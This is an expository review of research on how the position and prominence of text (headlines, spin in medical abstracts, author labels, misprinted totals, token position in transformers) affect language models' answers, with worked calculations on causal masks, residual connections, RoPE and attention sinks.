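Zhang's team also tested repeating the target problem. When they put a second copy at the end of an 8,000-token input, all nine models scored within four points of their usual score for that position. A second copy in the middle, next to the first, raised MiMo-v2-Flash from 22% to 70% and Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92%, presumably because the repetition marked the problem as the important one without moving it to the end. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose only from 68% to 72%, and Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 4%, so confusion about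 which problem to solve is probably not the only cause.

Using ordinary prose as filler removes the confusion. The team tried this with the first five models. At 64,000 tokens, three of them had accuracy with the problem in the middle within four points of their accuracy with it at the end. GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14 points, which could be chance. Qwen2.5-7B lost about 30 points at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens in two separate runs, so this small model has a real weakness in the middle of long inputs. The team did not test the four newer models with prose, so it is unknown how much of their loss comes from position.

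Similar surrounding text can cause errors without any change in a fact's position. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find one record among 300 in inputs of about 20,000 tokens, with the right record placed equally often at the beginning, middle and end. With unrelated filler, every model tested scored 100%. When all the records followed the same template but described different people or things, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1 to 96.7%, although only Claude's fall was statistically reliable. Similar names did less damage than a shared template, since Claude scored 100% when the other records had the same surname as the right one.

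The same team hid a fact in a novel, along with several similarly worded decoy sentences that gave different values. GPT-4o found the right value in all ten trials when the passage had 100 sentences around the fact, and in eight of ten trials at each of the longer lengths (300, 500 and 1,000 sentences). Every wrong answer was a value from one of the decoys. Ten trials per length are too few to establish a trend, but the type of error matches what Zhang's team found.

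Someone who gives a model forty monthly inspection reports with identical layouts has more reason to worry than someone who gives it one long report, because the model may take a figure from the wrong month.

### Which end do models favour?

Zhang's team compared only the middle and the end, so their results can't show whether models favour the beginning, as a headline reader does. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) tested the first, middle and last positions. They gave two small models 2,000 questions in each of five languages, again with randomly chosen passages as distractions.

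In all five languages, Llama 3 8B did best when the right passage came first, worse when it was in the middle and worst when it came last. The drop from first to last was only 2.1 points in English but 8.5 in Hindi. Of all the models discussed here, Llama 3 8B comes closest to a headline reader. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better when the passage came last in English, German and Hindi, but the difference between first and last was more than a point only in Hindi, where it was 2.4. It did best with the passage first in Vietnamese and in the middle in Russian.

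Llama still did best when the right passage came first, even in a version of the test that gave the right passage a relevance score of 1 and the others a score of 0. Across German, Hindi and Vietnamese, its average accuracy was lower with these scores (61.9%) than without them (68.7%).

Results are mixed for longer and more natural documents. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six languages. On factual questions, accuracy was lowest when the answer was in the middle of the report. But when the models had to choose the right sentence to fill a blank, most did best when the blank was in the middle. The researchers think this is because sentences at the beginning and end of these reports tend to sound alike, while those in the middle contain names and details that link them to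 the sentences around them.

The models' apparent preference for the end of a text may partly be a preference for text near the instructions. In the same benchmark, the instructions and answer options came after the report, and the models skipped blanks near the beginning most often. When the MGAL team moved the instructions to just after the opening part of the report, accuracy rose in that part and fell in parts further away. A user who puts the question before a long document could therefore get a different pattern of accuracy across the document from one who puts it after.

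With short prompts, position may hardly matter. In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Shamay (2026) gave models ten workplace messages at a time, about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens in total, and asked them to rate how relevant each was. Five were important, and Shamay placed these at the start, in the middle or at the end. Accuracy was no lower when they were in the middle, although the test could have missed a small difference. Putting them at the end instead of the start raised the average score by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

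The average hides differences between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.125 higher with the important messages at the end, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.070 higher. For Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference was at most 0.03. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.065 higher with the important messages at the start, but that could easily be chance. All the messages came from one person's work in a single week, and Shamay alone decided which were important. The task may also hide position bias, because a model rating every message can't ignore the ones in the middle as easily as a model giving a single answer.

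These are the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the eight studies discussed here, none of which tested the Claude 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families. Given the trend since 2023, those newer families may well show even less bias on simple questions, but Zhang's results suggest that an improvement on one test may not carry over to another.

### How much this resembles a headline reader

The position of a fact affects models' answers, but the opening rarely has a special advantage, so the first claim is mostly wrong about position for models in general. In moderately long inputs, accuracy is usually about as high for facts at the end as for facts at the beginning, and lower for those in the middle. In Veseli's tests with full context windows, the beginning was often the worst place for a fact. Only Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, showed the steady decline from beginning to end that the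 comparison with headline readers predicts.

The order of answer options is the main exception. Li and his co-authors found that models generally did best in the multiple-choice test when the correct option came first. In *MGAL*, models that were unsure tended to pick A or B, and accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank task fell from 24% to 16% when the most confusing wrong options moved from the end of the list to the beginning. This looks like settling for the first plausible answer, but it may partly be a bias toward the letters themselves. Choosing from a list of short options is also quite different from reading a report.

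When a large recent model has to find one fact among unrelated documents, its accuracy usually differs by only a few points between the best and worst positions. If such a model missed the cracked bearing on page 41 of the bridge report, it is unlikely to have done so just because of where the fact appeared.

Liu's and Li's document tests were designed so that one document has the answer and the others offer no alternative, so the model only has to find it. But the bridge report opens with "No urgent defects", which is itself an answer to the user's question. A model could easily find page 41 and still give the opening line more weight. If its answer followed whichever statement came first, it would be behaving like a headline reader, even if its accuracy stayed the same wherever the fact was placed in every test described here.

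## Headlines, framing and other prominent text

Besides being at the top of the bridge report, the line "No urgent defects" stands out because it is short, sounds official and directly answers the user's question. It might therefore outweigh the cracked bearing even if it appeared on page 30. Researchers have tested for this kind of salience by changing a text's headline, tone or stated author.

### One event under two headlines

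Suppose a valve at a chemical plant leaks 40 litres of ammonia solution. One newspaper runs the headline "Small leak at chemical plant", and another runs "Toxic leak sparks panic at chemical plant". Both print the same article, which reports that staff closed the valve within nine minutes, nobody was hurt and nothing left the site. A reader has to rate the event's severity from 1 to 5, and the article supports a rating of 2.

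Someone who reads only the headlines might answer 1 and 4. Someone who relies entirely on the article would answer 2 both times. A third reader might mix the two, giving the headline a weight of w:

rating = w × (rating from headline) + (1 − w) × (rating from article)

| Reading strategy | "Small leak" | "Toxic leak" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline only | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixture, with w = 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
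| Article only | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The mixture reduces the difference from 3 points to 0.6, leaving 20% of it. In this simple model, the share that remains equals the weight on the headline.

The headline-only answers make some sense, because newspapers tend to use stronger words for worse events. But readers have little of that reason to rely on the wording once they have an article that answers the question.

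### What the Chinese headline experiment found

Zhou and Zhang ran this kind of test in Chinese, using their 60 events with five headlines each. The table shows the average change in severity ratings from the neutral headline, on a five-point scale, and how much the bias shrank when the models were also given the article.

| Model | Emotional headline | Positive headline | Reduction with article |
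|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% |

All four models clearly used the article when they had it. If the reductions apply to the emotional headlines, shifts of about 0.16 to 0.35 of a point remained. In the terms of the chemical plant example, the models still gave the headline a weight of 20% to 46%. That seems too much for a line that should add nothing to the article, although some articles may have left the severity open to judgement.

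Those headlines were written for the experiment. With 29 pairs of real headlines, shown without their articles, the manipulative version raised severity ratings by only 0.19 to 0.54 of a point. Manipulative headlines are fairly common. Zhou and Zhang coded 63,926 headlines from three Chinese news outlets and put between 6.8% (Xinhua) and 17.2% (Jingchu Net) in their two most manipulative categories. The share was highest for health news, at 25.2%.

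The models also correctly rated slanted headlines as more misleading. A negative verb raised this rating by 0.33 of a point for LongCat and 1.06 for DeepSeek. Of the four models, DeepSeek had the largest increase in misleadingness ratings for the real manipulative headlines and the smallest increase in severity ratings. Detecting the slant may have helped DeepSeek discount the headlines, but four models are too few to establish this.

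The evidence from people is much more limited. Twenty people rated how misleading the headlines were, and the negative verb raised their ratings by 0.76 of a point, which is within the range for the models. They did not rate severity, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a headline sways models more easily than people.

### Reading more before choosing

When a model is asked to choose between two descriptions of the same outcome, the difference in wording carries no information about that outcome. For example, if an outbreak threatens 600 people, "200 people are saved for certain" and "400 people will die for certain" describe the same result. People tend to prefer this certain result when it is worded as a gain, and to gamble on saving everyone when it is worded as a loss.

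Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that with only the short description, all six models they tested chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. The researchers then let the models read up to four of seven cards with further details, such as costs and side effects. With four cards, the gap fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 and from 41 to 6 for GPT-4o. But Llama 4 Maverick still had a gap of 32 points, and GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 60 points to 66.

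These falls probably overstate how much the extra reading helped. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under the gain wording, so such reasons would mainly make them choose it more often under the loss wording, narrowing the gap. The researchers also changed the prompt's format when they added cards.

All six models had to answer without first reasoning at length. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026), in which the wording influenced conversational models but not reasoning models. Reasoning may therefore protect against this effect.

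### Spin in medical abstracts

In medical research, "spin" means reporting a trial in a way that makes the treatment look better than the data support. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how spin affects 22 models. It used 30 abstracts that presented a cancer treatment favourably even though the trial had found no significant benefit on its main measures. An earlier research team had rewritten each abstract to remove the spin. The models were given each version separately and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

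On average, the models' ratings were 3.38 points higher for the spun version. In the earlier study, 300 clinicians answered the same question after reading one abstract each, and spin raised their ratings by 0.71 points. The human estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 1.35, but 21 of the 22 models shifted by more than its upper limit.

The two versions of an abstract sometimes differed in content as well as tone. In a breast cancer example, both reported no significant difference in how soon the disease progressed. The spun version added that, among patients who responded, the median response lasted 19.0 months with the new treatment and 10.8 with the old one. The neutral version left out these two numbers and added figures on deaths. Different facts may therefore account for some of the 3.38 points. But the clinicians read abstracts from the same set of pairs, so this doesn't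 explain why the models shifted so much more.

Models could often recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time about whether an abstract contained spin, yet it rated treatments 2.50 points higher when the abstract was spun. A model can therefore detect slant in a text and still be influenced by it, which weakens the hopeful reading of DeepSeek's headline ratings.

Using one prompt to ask the models to check for spin and then rate the treatment reduced the average shift to 1.14 points. The prompt also included an instruction to be more sceptical of abstracts with spin, so the models may have lowered their ratings for those abstracts instead of weighing the results more carefully.

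Yun and colleagues repeated the main test with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The shift was 1.99 points, but GPT-4o had written the neutral versions and may have removed less of the spin than the human editors did. The models' plain-language summaries of spun abstracts also made treatments look better, at least to the three models that rated the summaries.

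All 22 models are now old, and the prompts asked for a score with no explanation. Spin also seems to be much less effective when the question is more specific. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal, a question with a right answer. o1, an early reasoning model, was right 92% of the time when given only the abstract's conclusions and 97% of the time when given the title and full abstract. The precision and recall figures imply that it mistook about 12 of the 104 failed trials for successes when it saw only the conclusions, and about 3 when it saw the title and full abstract.

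Koechli and colleagues looked at ten trials that o1 misjudged when given only the abstract's conclusions but judged correctly when given the full abstract. In six, the conclusions did not mention the trial's main goal. In two others, they said which treatment did better but not that it was the old one, so o1 apparently assumed it was the treatment being tested. Those two conclusions were hard to interpret without the rest of the abstract, but they were not spun.

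Asking a model "Did the trial meet its main goal?" will probably get a more reliable answer than asking "Is this treatment promising?" The second question leaves open how much the authors' enthusiasm should count.

### The name on a text

An author's name can be as prominent as a headline. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, later published in *Science Advances*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country or a language model.

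Average agreement was generally above 90% when no source was given. When the statement was attributed to "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.2 points across all topics and by 24.4 points on international politics, where Grok 2's fell by 14.2 points and OpenAI's o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

Individual cases could be much more extreme. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle, which treats Taiwan as part of China. Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was American.

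Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judge a statement against the views they expect its author to hold. If so, DeepSeek was in effect answering "Would a Chinese person say this?" instead of "Do I agree with this?" That is still a bad misreading, because the words "from China" outweighed a text that had not changed, but the result is weaker evidence that the models distrust Chinese people than it might first appear. Reasoning did not reliably prevent the error. DeepSeek Reasoner and o3-mini are both reasoning models, yet DeepSeek Reasoner had the largest fall on international politics and o3-mini the smallest.

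A label may influence a model more when the text gives it little basis for a decision, as in judgments of literary style, which have no correct answer. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of such judgments, models chose an AI-written text 54.5% of the time when authorship wasn't disclosed. This fell to 39.9% when the text was correctly labeled as AI-written and rose to 65.7% when it was falsely labeled as human-written.

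On factual questions, a label saying who wrote an answer can change how a model rates the answer without changing whether the model corrects it. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, showed models proposed answers labelled as their own or another model's. The models rated answers about 0.1 of a point higher on a seven-point scale when told the answers were their own. But when given the chance to correct wrong answers, all 34 model versions in the comparison corrected every one under either label. The errors may have been too easy for the label to make a difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will decide differently whenever its rating changes.

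The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias Until Source Is Revealed* suggests that people who use a model to assess texts ask it the same question with and without the source. A large difference between the answers would show that naming the source had affected the model's judgement.

### When the prominent statement is wrong

Prominent text can mislead a model even when the model also has evidence that contradicts it. Satla and Nagaraj tested this with 96 navigation maps, on which a model had to reach the square with the highest reward. Even when the models could see the whole map and all the rewards, misleading advice about the route lowered Command A's success rate by 18.75 percentage points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 13.54, compared with no advice.

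Much newer models make a similar mistake with financial records. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including some that ran Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 70 questions about scanned US Treasury records. For seven of the questions, a figure printed in the records disagreed with the totals in its own table. The agents answered correctly in 24% of their attempts at these questions and 41% of their attempts at the others. In most of the failed attempts at the seven questions, they gave the printed figure.

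For one question, agents had to work out how much the Census Bureau's net outlays for salaries and expenses changed between 1979 and 1980. The printed subtotal for 1979 is $50,521,194.74, but the rows above it add up to $50,531,194.75. The correct sum gives an increase of 9.11%, and the printed one gives 9.13%. In 30 attempts, agents answered 9.11% 17 times and 9.13% eight times. This was one of the easier cases, since agents succeeded in well under half of their attempts across the seven tasks.

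Seven tasks are too few to estimate the effect precisely, and they may have been harder for other reasons. Stronger evidence comes from 30 failed replies in which the agent reported the printed figure even though its own check had pointed to the right answer. Opus once wrote down the correct total and then added, "My answer uses the printed figure."

The agents' answers were partly defensible. Their instructions were to base every figure on the documents, with no guidance for a document that contradicted itself, and someone who wanted the officially published number would want the printed one. The grader also checked only the final number, so a reply that gave the printed number but explained the discrepancy would fail, even though a human reader could learn the correct total from it. The best reply would give the corrected figure and mention the misprint.

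In the Census Bureau table, the subtotal comes after the rows it adds up, so a preference for whatever comes first can't explain why the agents chose it. They seem to have trusted it because the document presented it as the total.

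## Why the design of a transformer favours the ends of its input

A headline or a printed total carries weight because of what it says and how it looks, but position can matter even when every token is alike. The transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, gives some positions more influence than others even before training, and a text of four tokens is enough to show why.

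### Why early tokens gain influence

The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Before training, a token spreads its attention almost equally over the tokens it can use, because the network's random starting values favour none of them. So token 1 draws only on itself, token 2 gives a weight of about ½ to each of the first two tokens, token 3 about ⅓ to each of the first three, and token 4 about ¼ to each of the first four. The last token matters most, because the model predicts the next word from it.

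After one layer, token 4 holds equal parts of all four tokens, so position makes no difference yet. In the second layer it again takes a quarter from each token, but most of them are now mixtures. Token 1 still holds only its own content. Token 2 is half token 1, token 3 is a third token 1, and token 4 is a quarter token 1. The original tokens therefore have these shares in the last position:

token 1: ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.521

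token 2: ¼ × (½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.271

token 3: ¼ × (⅓ + ¼) = 0.146

token 4: ¼ × ¼ = 0.063

Token 1 has the largest share because every later token passes on its information, so it reaches the last position by four routes, while token 4 has only one. A third layer would raise token 1's share to 0.720.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extends this calculation to long texts. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the text's length, and H is the number of layers, its influence relative to an equal share is

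(ln 1/x)^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

With two layers, a token 1% of the way through the text has 4.6 times an equal share, one at 50% has 0.69 times, and one at 90% has 0.11 times. If nothing else were involved, transformers would look very much like headline readers.

### Why the last token gains too

Transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's content forward and add it to what attention collects. As a simplification, suppose each layer gives the two equal weight. After two layers, a quarter of the last position's content has skipped attention both times, half has gone through attention once, and a quarter has gone through it twice.

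All of the first portion belongs to token 4. The second contains equal parts of the four tokens, and the third has the shares calculated above. So

token 4: ¼ × 1 + ½ × ¼ + ¼ × 0.063 = 0.391

token 1: ¼ × 0 + ½ × ¼ + ¼ × 0.521 = 0.255

Tokens 2 and 3 get 0.193 and 0.161. The shares now form a U shape, although the network is untrained and the tokens have no meaning.

However, the right-hand side of this U is a single token. Token 3, the next-to-last, has the smallest share of all. The same holds for longer texts if attention is equal, because only the last token has the advantage of carrying its own content forward. In a real prompt, that token usually belongs to the question or the formatting, so residual connections alone can't explain why the models in *Lost in the Middle* did well when the answer was in the last of 20 documents.

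### What rotary position encoding adds

A preference for a whole stretch of recent text can come from the way a model represents distance. To set an attention weight, the network compares two lists of numbers, one from each token. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, treats the numbers in each list as pairs, so that each pair is an arrow on a flat surface. It then turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If two arrows pointed the same way to begin with, their match after turning is proportional to

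cos(dθ)

where d is the number of tokens between them and θ is the angle per token. Neighbouring tokens' arrows turn by almost the same amount, so they still match. The slowest arrows typically turn by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so their match is still 0.995 at a distance of 1,000 tokens and falls to 0.54 at 10,000. Faster arrows go round many times, which makes their combined effect harder to analyse.

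Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, handle this by assuming that the model uses only the slowest-turning arrows, which earlier research suggests is roughly true of trained models. They show that RoPE then mildly favours nearby text within each layer, while the causal mask increases the influence of early text from layer to layer.

The balance is easier to see with a decay mask, an alternative to RoPE that subtracts a penalty of m for every token of distance. The most influential token then stands roughly

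t / (e^m − 1)

tokens before the last one, where t is one less than the number of layers. With m = 0.8, that is about 9 tokens back in a network of 12 layers and 38 tokens back in one of 48. Adding layers moves the peak towards the beginning, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end.

Wu and colleagues checked these predictions by training small networks to match an item with its label in a list of eight, where the answer was equally likely to be in any position. Adding layers strengthened the preference for early items. RoPE and the decay mask both weakened it, and the decay mask had the larger effect. The networks had only attention layers and a simple classifier, so the experiment tests the theory, not a working chatbot.

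Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, looked for the same two effects in Llama-3-8B, a trained model. They gave it a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and compared its normal accuracy with its accuracy when attention between documents was blocked. From the differences at each position, they concluded that the causal mask generally favours text far from the question and RoPE generally favours text close to it.

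### What happens in a deep network

The U shape in the four-token example disappears as layers are added. If each layer again averages attention and existing content equally, the shares after five layers are 0.588, 0.208, 0.109 and 0.095, falling steadily from beginning to end. After 24 layers, token 1's share would be 0.997. This happens because token 1 can't draw on any other token, so its content never changes, while each layer mixes a little more of it into the others.

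Wu and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks with attention and a causal mask but no residual connections. As the number of layers grows, the last position draws increasingly on the first token, until the other tokens contribute nothing. The proof assumes limits on the network's internal values, which guarantee every permitted token a minimum amount of attention. Trained models with dozens of layers do not behave this way, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem.

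Chowdhury attributes the last token's influence to the residual connection, which preserves it in a network of any given depth. But Chowdhury mixes attention and existing content in the same proportions in every layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that a fixed mixture only delays the collapse onto token 1, as the 24-layer figure shows.

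In their own theory, the weight on attention can differ between layers. If λ₁ is its weight in the first layer, λ₂ in the second and so on, the outcome at unlimited depth depends on the sum

λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

If the sum grows without limit, as it does with a constant weight of ½, the first token eventually outweighs all the others. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some influence however many layers follow. For example, weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1, and token 4 in the four-token example would then keep about 42% of the last position.

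This settles the mathematical disagreement, but no real network has infinitely many layers, and Herasimchyk and colleagues don't claim that the sum would stay finite if trained models were made deeper. In practice, the effect depends on how much attention contributes in the layers a model has. They estimated this for ten trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters and used it to predict how much each position in a 256-token text influences the next word. They measured the mismatch between predicted and actual influence as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other, as a share of the text's length. The mismatch averaged 0.62 for a theory without residual connections, 0.60 for one with a fixed half-and-half mixture and 0.09 for their own.

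Chowdhury objects that a theory which takes values from trained models can't show that the design alone causes the bias. This is fair, especially for the models with RoPE, where the predictions also use attention patterns learned in training. But Herasimchyk and colleagues have better evidence than the match between predicted and measured curves. They made attention's contribution 20% weaker or stronger in six models, which should shift influence towards the end or the beginning of the input, respectively. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero.

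### The same network before and after training

To separate the effects of design from those of training, Chowdhury tested Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, while its values were still random. Using texts of 2,048 tokens, Chowdhury measured how much a tiny change in each token would alter the network's internal state at the last position. Influence followed a U shape across the text, and the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least. Removing RoPE left the shape almost unchanged. This makes sense because an untrained network's arrows point in random directions, and turning a random arrow gives another random arrow.

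The trained model still had a U shape, now with a ratio of about 1,000. The advantage of the last token had spread over the final 10% to 15% of the text. Sharp peaks had also appeared. When the text consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, the peaks fell where one excerpt ended and another began, so the model had evidently learned in training to respond to boundaries.

Chowdhury concludes that the original shape survives training. In a separate run that followed a new network through its first 100 training steps, the middle did not catch up with the ends. But full training takes far more steps, and a trained model could have a U shape for other reasons, including the arrangement of the texts it learned from. The measurements from before training are much stronger evidence that the design has an effect.

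The paper also exaggerates how little influence the middle has. It describes a "dead zone" with influence of the order of 1/(H − 1)!, which for 24 layers is about 4 × 10⁻²³. A middle with one hundredth of the highest influence is far above that level. The formula describes content that goes through attention in every layer, but residual connections provide many routes that skip some layers, as Chowdhury acknowledges.

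Chowdhury also argues that developers who adjust position encodings to help models use the middle of a text have mistaken the cause. The measurements don't show this, because RoPE could matter in a trained network even if it has no effect on a random one. Wang's experiment with Llama-3-8B, a trained model, suggests that it does matter.

The causal mask and residual connections do not guarantee a U shape either. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) show mathematically that each can favour one end of the text, but that a U shape needs further conditions on the network's values. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample that satisfies their basic assumptions. In it, the last token gives 98% of its attention to the middle token, which ends up with 84% of the influence.

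### Attention sinks

When plotted, attention weights often look like an extreme form of headline reading. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the first token in a typical prompt. A token that receives a lot of attention but carries little meaning is called an attention sink.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, introduced the term "attention sink" after trying to save memory. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens while keeping only the most recent 1,024 in memory. Its perplexity rose to 5,158, meaning it was about as uncertain of each next token as if it were choosing among 5,158 equally likely ones. When they kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was only 5.40. It was 5.60 when they replaced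 those first four tokens with line breaks, so low perplexity depended on keeping some tokens in the first few positions, but hardly on which tokens they were.

Xiao and colleagues explain the attention given to the first token by the rule that attention weights must add up to one. Each layer has many attention heads, which calculate separate sets of weights and often respond to particular patterns. When no token is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is a convenient place because every later token can draw on it.

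Barbero and colleagues found a clear example in Gemma 7B. One attention head gives most of its attention to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that opens every text. The marker carries very little for the head to pass on, so the head has almost no effect unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

Attending to the first token is different from relying on the first sentence. In many models the first token is a marker placed before the user's text. The causal mask also prevents it from taking in later tokens, so it can't hold the meaning of the opening sentence or the document.

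Sinks may even reduce the build-up that favours early text. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the opening marker. They argue that sinks keep deep networks from blending all their tokens, and that models need sinks to learn from long texts. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, changed the design to suppress sinks without making the models worse at predicting text. They also found that sinks push some heads towards short-range connections, which would favour nearby words over the opening.

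Some sinks may do more than absorb spare attention. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, cites researchers who argue that sinks can hold global information and affect the output.

The causal mask only partly explains attention sinks, though Chowdhury calls it their true origin. The mask makes the first token available to all the others. In an untrained network each token spreads its attention almost equally, so the first token has a large total influence but does not become a sink until the network is trained.

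### From influence to answers

These theories all describe how much a token could affect the network's final state, but they don't show that a model will miss a fact in the middle. Chowdhury states that the measure of influence does not measure accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and accuracy to future work.

A trained model can overcome the disadvantage of the middle by attending to tokens unequally. In the four-token example with residual connections, token 3 had the smallest share, 0.161. Suppose the network learns to recognise token 3 as relevant, so that in the second layer the last token puts 0.9 of its attention on token 3 and divides the rest equally among tokens 1, 2 and 4. Token 3's share then rises to 0.365, the largest of the four. A real model can make such adjustments across many layers and heads, which helps explain why large recent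 models often answer simple questions almost equally well wherever the relevant fact appears in the text.

The design doesn't determine the direction of the bias either. Wang and colleagues asked models to choose the better answer in pairs from the RewardBench dataset. Qwen-1.5-4B was right 29.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. The much larger Qwen-1.5-110B was right 87.2% of the time when the better answer came first and 75.7% when it came second. Both models use a causal mask and RoPE. Larger models usually have more layers, which should favour the beginning according to Wu's theory, but differences in training could also explain the result.

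### Making the order of documents irrelevant

If the causal mask and position encoding cause the bias, changing both should remove it. Wang and colleagues change both with PINE (position-invariant inference), a method that works on existing models without further training.

PINE first lets the documents in a prompt attend to each other in both directions, so that no document has the advantage of coming first. It keeps the causal mask within each document. A model with no information about word order could not distinguish "the train hit the bridge" from "the bridge hit the train".

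PINE then gives the documents new position numbers. While the network processes document A, PINE numbers A as the last document and sorts the others by their relevance to A, with the most relevant closest. It calculates relevance from the attention scores before applying position encoding, so the original order does not affect the result. The words that follow the documents, including the answer, get their own ranking of the documents in the same way. Wang and colleagues prove that if PINE does this in every layer and every head, the output is the same for any order of the documents.

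PINE helped most when models judged pairs of answers to reasoning problems. Llama-3-70B's accuracy rose from 78.9% with the answers in random order to 87.6% with PINE. There was no such gain when models had to find an answer among several documents. Accuracy was 1.2 points higher than the same model's average without PINE when there were 10 documents, and 2.0 points lower when there were 20. PINE removes the risk of an unlucky order, but it doesn't necessarily make the model better at finding facts.

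PINE also takes more computing time, about twice as much for a pair of answers and eight times as much for 20 documents. Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code, so a better version could be faster. Because PINE changes the attention calculation, only someone who runs the model can use it, not someone who uses a chatbot through a website.

PINE would not help with the bridge report, because that is a single document and its opening line would still come first. Someone could split the report into pages and treat each as a separate document, but the model would then lose the order of the pages, which it may need if page 50 corrects something on page 41.

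## Does the habit come from web text?

A transformer's design favours certain positions whatever text it processes. The second claim in the comparison with headline readers is about the training text. News stories, encyclopaedia entries and many other web pages put their main point first, so a model trained on them may have learned that the start matters most.

The habit can come from web text only if important information appears near the start of training documents more often than it would by chance. The training task must also reward the model for using that pattern, and the model must keep using it on documents arranged differently, such as the bridge report. If this explanation is right, moving the important information in the training documents should change the bias, even with the same network design.

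A chatbot's training may not reward giving extra weight to the opening of a text. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and the last few words usually help with that more than the top of the page does. An embedding model is more likely to benefit, because it has to represent a whole page with one list of numbers. If the opening summarises the rest, giving it extra weight is an easy way to represent the page.

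### How front-loaded the training data are

*When Less Is Enough* (Kabir, Ahmed and Osama, 2026) used embeddings to compare 2,015 Bengali news headlines with each paragraph of their articles. The closest match was the first paragraph in 56% of the articles and one of the first three in 76%. All the articles were about religion. Short articles also raise these figures, since a random choice would pick the first of three paragraphs a third of the time. In the test portion of the same collection, 126 of 505 articles had three paragraphs or fewer.

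Data like these encourage lead bias, the tendency of a summary or search system to favour a document's opening. For years, the first three sentences of a news article, copied as a summary, were hard for trained systems to beat. Similarly, Kabir and his co-authors found that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote headlines slightly closer to the originals when it had only the first paragraph than when it had the whole article. Llama-3.3-70B did as well with the first three paragraphs as with the whole article.

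The skew towards beginnings in Yu and colleagues' Wikipedia search queries is partly due to how strictly the queries were filtered. Beginnings made up 46% of the surviving queries when the three ranking models only had to score the intended third of an article highest, and 70% when the team also required a margin of 0.3. Wikipedia openings probably do contain more that a query can single out.

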